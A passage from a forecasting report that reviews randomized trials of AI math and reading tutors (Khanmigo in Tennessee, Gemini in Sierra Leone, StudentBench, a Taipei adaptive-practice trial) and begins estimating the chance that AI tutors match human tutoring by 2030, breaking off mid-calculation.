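Oreopoulos and Low believe their trial of an AI tutor in public schools is the largest and longest so far. It ran from 2024 to 2026 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where middle-school students who were behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each of 18 schools, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions practising on Khan Academy, where students could open the AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. In total, 28 grades had the programme and 25 continued their usual remedial work.

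The outcome was students' scores on the MAP mathematics test, a broad test that the district gives three times a year. The main analysis used 6,902 pairs of scores, each pair from one student at the start and end of a term, and found a gain of 0.04 SD per term. The table shows the results by school year, with confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| | First year | Second year | Both years |
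|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the offer (SD) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.05 to 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Average share of terms spent in the sessions | 84% | 61% | 72% |
| Implied effect of a full year in the sessions (SD) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The second year looks better, and students practised more that year, but the difference between the years could easily be due to chance.

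Students left the remedial sessions once their scores were high enough, and by the last term 40% of those in the analysis no longer attended. Oreopoulos and Low kept these students in the analysis because dropping them would have removed the ones who improved most. Keeping them in dilutes the estimated effect of being offered the sessions, so Oreopoulos and Low also estimated the effect of attending for a full year. The result was 0.14 SD, which Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, calls the number to "anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is a fair guide to a programme that keeps the same students all year, but it comes from the better of the two years. It is also too high if students who left the sessions kept some of the benefit.

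The trial came too early to count towards question C, but it shows that the result could be close. The second-year estimate of 0.084 SD would pass C's minimum of 0.075 SD, and its 90% interval (about 0.02 to 0.15) is above zero. The two-year average of 0.062 SD would narrowly miss the minimum.

Khan Academy uses each student's MAP scores to choose exercises in the areas the MAP covers, so students may have practised what that test measures more than they would have with other software. Tennessee's annual test has no such link to Khan Academy, and Oreopoulos and Low registered it as a second main outcome. Their August 2026 paper does not include those results, which they plan to add. A gain of similar size on the state test would make the MAP result much more convincing.

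### Whether the AI tutor caused the gain

In the comparison group, teachers in 14 of the 18 schools used other practice software in their remedial sessions, most often a program called Waggle, and four of those schools used nothing else. The trial therefore mostly compared Khan Academy and Khanmigo with a mixture of teaching and rival software. The effect might have been larger if the comparison group had used no software.

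Khan Academy also produces gains without an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low cite an estimate by Taryn Eames and colleagues (2026) that an hour of Khan Academy practice without Khanmigo adds 0.0047 SD on average, and 0.0086 SD in classrooms where students master skills most efficiently. The Tennessee programme added 0.0072 SD per hour over the two years, which is between those two figures.

The estimates without AI are less reliable than those from a randomized trial. Khan Academy's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* explains that they rely on changes in how much teachers used the platform. If teachers who increased their use were also improving in other ways, the estimates are too high.

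In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, an article about the trial for the education news site the Hechinger Report, Barshay (2026) concludes that the AI tutor added nothing. That is possible, but the trial can't show it, because no group had Khan Academy without Khanmigo. The gap between 0.0072 and 0.0047 SD per hour would amount to about 0.03 SD over the second year's 10.8 hours of practice. Khanmigo might have contributed that much, and the margin of error allows for more.

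Question C asks about the effect of offering an AI tutor, which schools usually buy together with practice software. A product could therefore reach the human benchmark even if students hardly ever talked to the tutor. Forecasting the value of the conversation itself would require a comparison group with the same software and no AI.

### How often students asked for help

Oreopoulos and Low matched messages to exercise records for 563 students in the second year. Of these, 96% sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. When students wrote after a mistake, they typically sent three messages.

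| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Short answers to Khanmigo's questions, without explanation | 39% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24% |
| Mathematical questions or steps of reasoning | 15% |
| Low-effort replies, such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 13% |
| Jokes, chat and other off-task messages | 9% |

The short answers are hard to interpret, because a student who types "48" may be doing as little as possible or may just be answering the question. But few students explained their thinking or asked about the mathematics, and those are the exchanges in which a conversational tutor should have the biggest advantage over a written hint.

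The low use has several plausible explanations. Barshay reports that many students tried to get answers from Khanmigo and largely stopped using it when it responded with questions. Some may not have known what to ask. Students also sat in groups of about four to eight with a teacher or specialist, so some probably asked the adult instead.

Having to open the chat does not seem to have been the main obstacle to using the tutor. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote or how many messages they sent. They compared use before and after the change rather than running a randomized test, but a large jump in use would have been obvious.

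### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

Google tested its Gemini chatbot in 48 mathematics classrooms across 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half of the classrooms in each school and grade were randomly assigned to use Gemini. For eight weeks, teachers in those classrooms were to build two of their four weekly lessons around Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which is designed to ask questions and rarely give solutions. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

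Students averaged about 15 hours of use, compared with the 12 that Google had requested. The estimated effect of offering the lessons was 0.258 SD, but the margin of error is wide (0.027 to 0.488), so the true effect could be very small or larger than that of most human tutoring programmes. Half of the test covered material from the weeks of the trial, which makes a large effect easier to obtain than if the whole test had been broad.

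The effect varied widely between students. For each SD higher that students scored at the start, their gain was about 0.2 SD larger. The benefit also came entirely from grade 8, where the estimated effect was 0.35 SD, while grade 7 students with Gemini did 0.08 SD worse than those without it. Google had planned to compare the grades, but grade 7 had only 16 classrooms, so the negative result may not hold elsewhere. Still, an AI tutor that mainly helps stronger students would be a poor replacement for tutoring programmes, which usually serve weaker ones.

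The result is also less certain for two smaller reasons. The students with Gemini started about 0.17 SD behind, and without adjusting for starting scores, the effect is 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. Students in the Gemini classrooms were slightly more likely to take the final test (93% versus 91%), although dropping out was unrelated to group, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026). A gap that small probably did not affect the result much.

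Students' messages show the contrast with Tennessee most clearly. Google classified 97% of messages in Sierra Leone as part of conversations about the mathematics topics, and only 5% as part of conversations aimed mainly at getting a solution. The solution-seeking share fell from 25% in the first week to 6% in the last. Google and the Tennessee researchers classified messages differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But talking to the AI was the lesson in Sierra Leone, where teachers wrote prompts to get students started, whereas in Tennessee it was an optional extra during practice.

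Two other African trials found gains. Martin De Simone and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot in Nigerian secondary schools, and Contractor and Reyes convert the effects in English to 0.21 and 0.24 SD. In Ghana, Owen Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested Rori, a mathematics tutor that students use through WhatsApp, in two school sessions a week. Oreopoulos and Low report that Rori raised growth scores, which measure each student's improvement, by about 0.36 SD. If the researchers divided the gain by the SD of those improvements, the effect would be about 0.12 to 0.24 SD of ordinary scores by Kraft's rule of thumb.

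All three trials probably overstate what an AI tutor would add in a well-staffed school. Google notes that qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and earlier mathematics software had larger effects where it replaced weak teaching.

### Voluntary use and the "5 percent problem"

In a 2024 article for Education Next, Laurence Holt argued that studies of educational software often report results only for the small minority of students who use it as recommended, which he called the "5 percent problem". The blog Curmudgucation (2024) quotes one of his examples, a Khan Academy study of 99 districts that found an effect of 0.26 SD for students who used the program as recommended. If 5% of students gained that much and the others gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.013 SD. Even that may overstate the program's effect, because students who follow the recommendations are often already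 more motivated.

The 5% figure is a rule of thumb, and the share depends heavily on how schools organize the time. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) compares it with the 69% of students in Sierra Leone who reached Google's target. But the 5% figure describes software that students can easily ignore. In Sierra Leone, teachers ran the sessions during lessons, and every school had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems.

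Setting time aside doesn't guarantee use either. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 American elementary students. Schools were supposed to give students at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Among students who worked without a human tutor, only 61% in one district and 53% in the other ever used the program. Average use was 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week, far below the 30 minutes the provider considers necessary to benefit. Students who were already doing well were more likely to use it.

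A newer study found wider use, though it set a low threshold for use. Goblins is an AI math tutor that students can talk to aloud, and about 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in 2025–26. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that half of them solved at least two problems a week. Those students scored 0.11 SD higher on a standardized test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. Students were not randomly assigned to use it, so the difference may reflect motivation. Only 6% used it for at least half an hour a week, close to Holt's 5%.

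Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) describes evaluations of AI tools covering about 21,000 students in 14 states, with results due over the following months. These studies also compare users with similar non-users, so they will give better evidence of how much students use AI tutors than of how much they learn from them.

### Multiplying hours by the effect per hour

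A simple equation connects use to results:

effect of the offer = average hours used × effect per hour

The average hours of practice must include students who never used the tutor. In the second year in Tennessee, students offered the programme practised for an average of 10.8 hours, and each hour added 0.0079 SD. The product is 0.085 SD, which matches the measured effect apart from rounding. In Sierra Leone, 15 hours at 0.016 SD per hour gives 0.24 SD, slightly below the measured 0.258 because the published figures are rounded.

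Multiplying the hours by the effect per hour always gives the total effect, because the researchers calculated the effect per hour by dividing the total effect by the hours. The equation becomes useful when a forecaster changes one of the numbers. At Tennessee's two-year rate of 0.0072 SD per hour, an AI tutor would need about 10.4 hours of use per student offered it to reach question C's minimum of 0.075 SD. At the first year's 5.7 hours, it would reach only 0.04 SD.

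The same calculation for Saga's human tutoring in Chicago shows how easily an effect per hour can mislead. Saga schedules 45 minutes of tutoring a day, or 135 hours over a 180-day school year. The table compares students who took part in Saga with Tennessee students who spent the whole second year in the remedial sessions.

| | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Saga |
|---|---|---|
| Hours scheduled | 75 to 120 | 135 |
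| Hours used | About 18 | 34 to 82 |
| Effect of taking part (SD) | 0.14 | 0.18 to 0.40 |
| Effect per hour used (SD) | 0.008 | About 0.005 |
| Effect per scheduled hour (SD) | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.003 |

(Saga's 0.005 assumes that the larger effects came with more hours.)

The software appears to do better than the human tutors per hour used, but no better, and possibly worse, per scheduled hour. Khan Academy's records count only time spent learning on the platform, whereas an hour of human tutoring includes greetings, late arrivals and lapses in concentration. A school has to fit every scheduled hour into its timetable, so the comparison per scheduled hour, in the bottom row, is often more relevant for planning.

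The comparison groups also differed. Saga's students had tutoring on top of their normal mathematics lessons. Students in Tennessee swapped one kind of remedial practice for another, so the 0.008 SD is the extra gain from an hour of the new practice over an hour of the old. In Sierra Leone, an hour with Gemini replaced an hour of ordinary teaching.

Students may also gain more per hour from early tutoring than from later tutoring. Suppose a tutor adds 0.10 SD in the first 10 hours and another 0.10 SD over the next 30. A 10-hour study would report 0.010 SD per hour, and a 40-hour study would report 0.005. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply Tennessee's 0.0079 SD per hour by Saga's 34 hours and predict a gain of 0.27 SD. Tennessee's results weakly suggest diminishing returns. In the programme's second year, new students gained 0.22 SD and returning students gained 0.09. Oreopoulos and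 Low treat this comparison as exploratory, because the students who still needed remedial help after a year were a selected group.

Students in the Tennessee trial spent most of their hours on the platform practicing without any conversation. The trial can therefore only estimate the effect per hour on a platform that included an AI tutor, not the effect per hour of AI tutoring.

### What a human tutor adds to use

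A human tutor gives a student an appointment, notices if she does nothing, and often builds a relationship that makes her want to turn up. These three things are easy to confuse, but the trials partly separate them.

Tennessee students attended 94% of their scheduled remedial sessions, and the programme got them to practise, but they had no one to start a conversation when they went wrong, as a human tutor would. In the LearnLM trial in British schools, the platform opened the chat for pupils, so the trial's good results don't show whether pupils would have asked for help themselves.

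Robinson and colleagues tested the effects of accountability and relationships more directly. They randomly assigned some students to use the AI reading tutor in small groups with a person who encouraged them but did not teach reading. These helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle-school students in the other. Check-ins and reflection took up about half of each session, which left less time for the software. Even so, students with a helper read 71% more stories in one district and 80% more in the other.

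These were large increases from a very low base. The helpers added about one minute of use a week in one district and four in the other, or roughly 22 and 98 minutes over the programme. Reading scores did not improve. The estimated effects were −0.05 and −0.13 SD, and neither was statistically significant. At Tennessee's rate, 98 extra minutes would add about 0.01 SD, far too little for trials of this size to detect. The results therefore show only that this much extra use was not enough to produce a detectable gain, so they don't rule out that human support can improve achievement.

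How much students used the tutor depended more on their school than on whether they had a helper. Without helpers, average use ranged from about one minute a week at some sites to 18 minutes at one school. A helper can encourage students only during sessions that take place.

A trial in India suggests that supervision can raise scores much more when it ensures regular practice. The trial covered about 5,500 students in 74 schools. All of them had Khan Academy, but the report mentions no AI tutor. Khan Academy reports that students whose computer-lab supervisor ensured about an hour of use a week scored 0.44 to 0.47 SD higher than students without a supervisor. Its *What a Randomized Control Trial in Uttar Pradesh, India, Teaches Us* takes this as evidence that results depend on how schools use the platform. But extra hours alone probably can't explain such a large gain, since even 30 more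 hours at the American rates would add only 0.14 to 0.26 SD. The supervisors may also have helped students with the mathematics, or an hour of practice may raise scores more in those schools.

Human tutoring programmes also lose many hours, which helps AI tutors on question C. Tennessee's 10.8 hours of practice in the second year was near the bottom of the range for the eight school systems that Bhatt and colleagues studied, which averaged about 11 to 38 hours of tutoring. An AI tutor only has to match the attendance of an ordinary large programme, not that of Saga's students.

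### Whether better design could raise use

Khan and other optimists about AI tutors argue that students ignored a badly designed product, and that a better one could supply much of what a human tutor adds. Students had to ask Khanmigo for help. Khan told Barshay that the newer version offers help automatically after a mistake, and that he plans to give students credit for working through their errors with the tutor. Software can also send reminders, report inactivity to a teacher and keep a record of what each student found hard.

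Some of the evidence supports him. In a related experiment lasting one class period in the same district, Oreopoulos and Low varied whether students had to use an AI tutor after mistakes. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right. A week later, the effect on a short test was positive but small, and too imprecise to rule out zero. Jing Liu, who led the Goblins study, thinks students there used the tutor partly because they could speak to a cartoon version of their own teacher.

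More conversation also takes time away from practice. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, who practised with or without AI support. Those with AI worked through fewer questions but answered more accurately. In Tennessee's remedial sessions, gains correlated with the number of skills students mastered, so a tutor that doubled the conversation and halved the practice might not have helped.

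An AI tutor can lower engagement with the rest of a course. At the University of Maryland, Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their classes in autumn 2025. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026) reports that, among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and activity on the course website by 0.90 SD. With only 30 instructors, differences between them could explain some of this, and grades are not the same as scores on an unaided test. But if students treat an AI tutor as a substitute for the reading and exercises, making it more appealing could lower their engagement with the course further.

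Researchers could test the optimists' claim by randomly assigning classes to an AI tutor that starts conversations, the same tutor with a person responsible for keeping students working, or the practice software alone, all with the same scheduled time. If the AI tutor alone kept students working as well as the tutor with a person did, and its students learned as much by the end of the year, human tutors would have lost one of their main advantages. Robinson and colleagues tested only the human part of that comparison, and use was so low that the effect on learning remains unknown.

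## Allowing for better models and better design

By the time Oreopoulos and Low published their Tennessee results in August 2026, Khan Academy had replaced the version of Khanmigo the students had used. Anyone forecasting to 2030 has to guess how much better later AI tutors will be. There is little evidence so far that students learn more per hour with a stronger model, but a trial in Taipei suggests that better software around the model can raise scores.

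### Whether stronger models teach more

*StudentBench*'s finding that AI and human tutors produced similar gains is an average over models of very different size and price. The table shows some of them separately. Gains are in percentage points between the two tests, adjusted for starting scores. (The Opus models are Anthropic's, the GPT models OpenAI's, and Gemma and Gemini Google's.)

| Tutor | Gain (95% confidence interval) |
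|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, extra reasoning | 16.0 (13.7 to 18.4) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 (13.4 to 17.9) |
| Human tutors | 14.9 (12.4 to 17.3) |
| Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 13.6 (11.3 to 16.0) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 (10.7 to 15.5) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.0 (10.9 to 15.0) |
| Opus 5 | 12.6 (9.8 to 15.4) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.1 (9.7 to 14.5) |
| No tutor | 7.8 (5.8 to 9.7) |

The best of the 12 AI tutors in this comparison finished 3.9 points ahead of the worst, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. Northcutt and colleagues tested for differences among the 12 and detected none (p = 0.755, corrected for three such tests).

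Gemma 4 31B, a small model that anyone can download, was the cheapest AI tutor, and it narrowly passed the test of equivalence with human tutors. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −3.93 to 1.75 points. GPT-5.5 Pro cost over 300 times as much and produced a gain 2.6 points larger, a difference within the margin of error. The rank correlation between cost and gain across the 12 tutors was 0.38, below the nearly 0.6 needed for statistical significance with so few tutors.

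Newer models didn't clearly do better either. Opus 5 most often used the teaching behaviours the researchers looked for, such as asking students to explain their reasoning, but its estimated gain was below that of the older Opus 4.8. The gains for three successive versions of Gemini Flash were 14.3, 12.1 and 14.1 points. The cleanest comparison is between the two settings of the same model, Opus 4.8, where extra reasoning added 2.4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.9 to 5.7.

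These results don't prove that the models teach equally well. With about 160 sessions per tutor, the study would miss a true difference of 3 points, half the average gain from AI tutoring, more than half the time. It also covered material that all these models probably handle well. A stronger model might matter more in a harder subject, or over a term, when a tutor has to plan ahead and notice recurring problems.

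Giving the model more detailed teaching instructions had no clear effect. In a pilot with 326 sessions, students gained 14.3 points with short instructions and 8.9 with long ones. Later groups using two other models did better with long instructions. Neither difference was statistically significant after adjustment, and the later groups took part at different times.

### Reply speed

Students sent more messages to AI tutors that replied faster. Across the 12 tutors, the rank correlation between reply time and number of messages was −0.81, but the correlation between reply time and learning was almost zero. GPT-5.5 Pro typically took 31 seconds to reply and received the fewest messages, yet had the second-highest learning gain.

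Northcutt and colleagues found a chain of associations within the 1,137 quantitative sessions they analysed, comparing students who had the same AI tutor:

- Replies that took 10 seconds less went with 5.2 more student messages.
- Ten more messages went with 0.52 more practice problems right at the first attempt.
- Ten more correct problems went with 5.6 more points on the test.

If we multiply these together, replies 10 seconds faster would produce about 0.27 more correct problems and 0.15 more points. The AI tutors' advantage over no tutoring in this section was 6.86 points, so faster replies would raise scores very little this way, even if every link were causal.

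The links may well not be causal. Slow replies use up part of a fixed hour, so some of the extra messages are there only because faster replies leave time for them. A confused student may ask questions that need long answers and also get fewer problems right. The associations weren't statistically significant in the verbal section, and the researchers chose which measures to display after comparing several. A better test would be to randomly delay one model's replies and measure whether students learned less.

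### A tutor that starts the conversation

Speaking up after a mistake is probably the easiest of a human tutor's habits to copy. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports an experiment with more than 6,000 students in which the practice software NUMI could walk students through a problem they had just got wrong. Half the students also had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, which gave them a reason to pay attention to the help.

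That rule on its own raised the share of students who reached three in a row by 29 percentage points, but it didn't improve their scores a week later. Among students under the rule, those with AI did about three points better than those without on a question about the first exercise they practised. If about half of students got that question right, this is an effect of roughly 0.06 SD. The difference was only marginally significant and came from one question after one lesson.

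There is even less evidence on other changes. Oreopoulos and Low leave open whether voice, vision or a memory of the student would get students to use the tutor more. *StudentBench* didn't test voice, since all its AI tutors typed. Vanacore and colleagues recommend that AI tutors estimate what a student knows and detect feelings such as boredom, as older tutoring software does. Both would help an AI tutor decide when to step in. Researchers still need to test whether a tutor teaches a student more if it remembers her for months.

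### Choosing the next problem

The strongest evidence for better design comes from Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools and gave every student the same lessons and the same AI tutor. They randomly assigned students to a fixed sequence of practice problems, from easy to hard, or to a sequence that the software chose for each student as follows:

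1. The software keeps many possible descriptions of the student, each with a starting level, a learning speed and a ceiling.
2. After each problem, a language model estimates how many serious attempts the student made and how productive her conversation with the tutor was. Correcting the logic of a program counts as serious, but changing the spacing doesn't.
3. The software gives more weight to the descriptions that fit this evidence.
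4. It simulates many possible sequences of problems at four levels of difficulty, finds the one that should teach her most, and sets its first problem. Then it repeats the process.

On a written exam without devices, students given the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained 0.215 SD and students who already knew some Python gained 0.008 SD, though a rough calculation suggests that chance could explain this difference.

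Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive sequence spent longer on them and made more attempts. In the researchers' analysis, this extra effort explains essentially all of the gain. They didn't randomly assign effort, so that explanation is less certain than the 0.15 SD gain. If it's right, software can get students to work harder without anyone changing the timetable.

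Adding 0.15 SD to the results of other AI tutors would be a mistake. The exam covered only the course material, so the effect on a broad test would probably be about half as large. The students were working for a certificate they could use in college applications, and the analysis leaves out about a quarter of those who enrolled, including dropouts. The study compared the tutor with a fixed sequence, whereas Khan Academy already uses students' test scores to choose exercises. The paper equates the gain with six to nine months of schooling, a conversion that Chung told The Hechinger Report was "not a perfect estimate".

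### Khanmigo's 2026 redesign

Khan compares the first version of Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to ask for help. "Some will; most won't," he said in an interview published in the Miami Herald, *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He said Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for many students.

Khan Academy had already announced a rebuilt platform for school districts in October 2025. Its lead engineer said some children found the old one boring and a bit confusing, according to THE Journal's *Khan Academy Revamps Platform for School Districts* (2025). Districts piloted the new version during the 2025–26 school year, and Khan Academy scheduled its release to all American teachers for late June 2026. Khanmigo now activates during practice without the student having to ask a question. According to Khan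 Academy's *Learning in the Open*, the tutor also receives information on which skills a student has mastered and can suggest reviewing earlier ones. The platform also splits work into short "missions" and rewards weekly streaks.

Few results are public. In Tennessee, making the chat open automatically had no detectable effect on messages, but that was a much smaller change than the full redesign. *Learning in the Open* reports that some changes are working well and others need improvement. Khan Academy's *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice* describes a feature that lets Khanmigo respond when a student moves part of a graph. It mentions "preliminary signs" that students engage more and are more likely to get the next problem right without help. Success on the next problem is measured in the same session, so it can't show what students remember. No trial of the redesign's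 effect on test scores appears to have been published by early December 2026.

In *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, Dan Meyer argues that the software survives but the idea of a program that tutors as well as a human has died. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan rejects the conclusion that AI tutoring failed. He accepts that the first version changed learning less than many people had hoped, but treats that as something developers learn by putting a new tool in classrooms.

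### Two views of the pace of change

Optimists expect rapid progress to remove today's limits. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that their result may be a lower bound on what AI tutors can do, because models keep improving and getting cheaper. They note that scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, rose from 76% to 89% across successive versions of Gemini Flash between May and September 2026. On this view, an agent that acts without being asked could message students who stop practising and follow up on their mistakes, so low use of Khanmigo is weak evidence about later tools.

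Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to improve quickly, and they call AI transformative. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Their argument is about AI in general, but it fits schools well. A school has to find time for tutoring, train staff and keep sessions going through test weeks and absences. Teaching is also hard to check, because nobody can tell at the end of a chat what a student will remember months later.

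Practice time in Tennessee nearly doubled in the second year, when the sessions ran for more weeks and schools had more experience with the programme. This supports Kapoor and colleagues. The Taipei trial supports the optimists' belief that software can change how hard students work, although the improvement came from choosing problems better rather than from a stronger model. The two sides disagree most about whether software can overcome a student's reluctance to ask for help, or whether that takes an adult the student knows. Messages from an agent are easy to ignore, and students may tire of them.

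### Why the evidence lags behind the tools

The Tennessee trial began in 2024, using a product launched in 2023, and its results appeared in August 2026. Chung and colleagues ran their course from January to June 2025 and posted a draft in March 2026. *StudentBench* was much faster, with sessions in summer 2026 and a paper in September, but even that paper lists newer models it didn't test, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

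A trial for question A can therefore test models that are only a few months old. Question C requires a full school year, and schools usually choose their software before the year starts. The dates below are rough estimates for one-year trials.

| School year of the trial | School chooses the AI tutor by | Results likely to appear |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | Summer 2026 | Late 2027 or 2028 |
| 2027–28 | Summer 2027 | Late 2028 or 2029 |
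| 2028–29 | Summer 2028 | Late 2029 or 2030 |
| 2029–30 | Summer 2029 | Late 2030 or 2031 |

Results published by the end of 2028 will therefore mostly concern tools from 2026 and 2027. A breakthrough in 2029 might not affect question C, because results from the last row could miss the deadline of 31 December 2030. Two-year trials have a longer delay. Companies can shorten the delay by updating a tutor partway through a trial, as Khan Academy did in Tennessee, but the result is then an average over different versions.

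### Widening the forecast without assuming success

A forecaster can allow for progress by listing several ways the tools might change before a trial starts and giving each a probability. Suppose today's AI tutors would raise scores by 0.07 SD in a large programme over a year, with a 90% range of 0.00 to 0.14. The probabilities in this example are judgements.

| Change in the tools | Probability | Added effect (SD) |
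|---|---|---|
| Worse results, for example because the novelty wears off | 10% | −0.03 |
| No real difference | 40% | 0 |
| Modest improvement | 35% | +0.03 |
| Large improvement | 15% | +0.10 |

The modest improvement is slightly smaller than the Taipei effect after halving it once to account for the narrow exam and again to account for the motivated students and ordinary school conditions. The large improvement would require big changes in both how much students use the tutor and how well it teaches. In Tennessee's second year, for example, students would have needed about 18 hours of practice instead of 10.8, and each hour would have had to add 0.010 SD instead of 0.008.

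Combining the four cases raises the average forecast from 0.07 to about 0.09 SD and changes the 90% range to about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The top of the range rises by 0.05 SD, but the bottom barely changes because half of the probability is still on no improvement or a decline. Adding 0.10 SD to the original forecast would give a range of 0.10 to 0.24 SD, but that would treat the large improvement as certain.

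The probabilities should depend on when the results are due. For trials reporting by 2028, the probability of a large improvement might be 5% instead of 15%, since schools have already chosen many of the tools. A clear increase in use across whole classes with the redesigned Khanmigo would be a good reason to raise that probability again. So would a randomized trial in which a tutor that starts conversations beats the same practice software without AI on a delayed test taken without help. Higher scores for new models on coding or mathematics benchmarks would be a much weaker reason, since differences in capability had no detectable effect on learning in *StudentBench*.

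## Calculating the forecast

If at least two suitable trials appear, we estimate about a 45% chance that AI tutors will match human tutoring at scale by the end of 2030 (question C). All the probabilities for questions A to D below are our own judgements. We show the assumptions and arithmetic behind them so that readers can change any assumption they disagree with and recalculate.

### How well people predict trial results

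*A national megastudy shows that email nudges to elementary school teachers boost...* (Duckworth, Ko and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 sets of weekly emails in autumn 2021, sent to teachers whose students used Zearn Math, an online platform. The trial covered nearly 3 million students. On average, behavioural scientists who had helped design the emails predicted that students would complete 60% more lessons, teachers predicted 145% more and Zearn's staff 215% more. The actual average increase was 1.9%. A few extreme guesses raised the scientists' average, but their median prediction was still about 23%. The three groups largely agreed on which emails would work best, but their rankings didn't reliably predict the results.

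That is an unusually bad miss, but other evidence points the same way. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) found that 640 behavioural scientists did no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect". In *Forecasting Social Science*, expertise in a field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023) cites an experiment in which forecasters, particularly self-declared experts, stayed too optimistic even after learning that a pilot had found no effect.

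People have also overestimated what AI does for learners. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* describes a trial in which 5.2% of novices with language models completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Most forecasters had expected higher success rates in both groups. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI access changes test scores. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed close to the measured effect, while the others guessed too high.

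AI models may now forecast study results better than most people. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and compared their forecasts with results published later. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD across 862 forecasts from 21 papers, compared with 0.082 SD for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The studies' detailed plans may have made them easier to forecast, and few forecasters can check whether a model has already seen a result. Still, asking such a model to forecast a registered AI tutor trial is an easy way to check one's own guess.

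### The starting estimate for question C

The reference class, the set of past cases to compare with, should be trials of year-long mathematics software programmes offered to whole groups of students. Few of these trials involve AI tutors, so we combine four kinds of evidence. We weight each kind by our judgement of how closely it resembles the situation in question C.

| Evidence | Effect (SD) | Adjustment | Adjusted effect (SD) | Weight |
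|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo in Tennessee, both years | 0.06 | Add 0.01, because most comparison schools used rival software | 0.07 | 40% |
| Earlier mathematics software in schools | 0.05 to 0.20 | Go below the midpoint, because the largest trial averaged 0.07 | 0.09 | 30% |
| Larger short experiments with AI | 0.09 | Halve for narrow tests, then take off a little for lower use over a year | 0.04 | 15% |
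| Large trials of all kinds of education programme | 0.03 | None | 0.03 | 15% |

The weighted average is 0.066 SD. Since forecasters usually guess too high, we lower it to 0.06. We also need two measures of uncertainty:

- **The average effect may be wrong.** A standard error of 0.04 SD gives a 90% range of about −0.01 to 0.13.
- **True effects differ between programmes.** We use a spread of 0.07 SD, which is roughly what Kraft and colleagues' results imply for human tutoring programmes with 400 to 999 students. AI tutors may vary more, because use varies so much.

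### Why the prediction interval matters

The confidence interval covers only the first of these uncertainties, and the prediction interval covers both:

confidence interval = average ± 1.96 × SE

prediction interval = average ± 1.96 × √(*τ*² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the average, and *τ* (tau) is the spread of true effects between programmes. With only a few studies, the multiplier should be larger than 1.96. For today's AI tutors, the 95% confidence interval is −0.02 to 0.14 SD. The prediction interval is 0.06 ± 1.96 × √(0.07² + 0.04²), or about −0.10 to 0.22 SD.

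If many more trials cut the standard error to 0.01, the confidence interval would narrow to 0.04–0.08. The prediction interval would still run from −0.08 to 0.20, because the differences between schools would remain. Question C will probably depend on two or three new trials, so the answer could vary greatly with the schools and products they cover. A forecaster who used only the confidence interval would be much too sure of the answer.

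### The chance of passing

We assume that three trials qualify and that the panel sets the human benchmark at 0.10 SD. We also assume that each trial measures its effect with a standard error of 0.04 SD, about the same as in Tennessee. The pooled estimate must then be at least 0.075 SD, with a 90% interval entirely above zero.

1. One trial's measured effect varies around the average by √(0.07² + 0.04²), or 0.081 SD.
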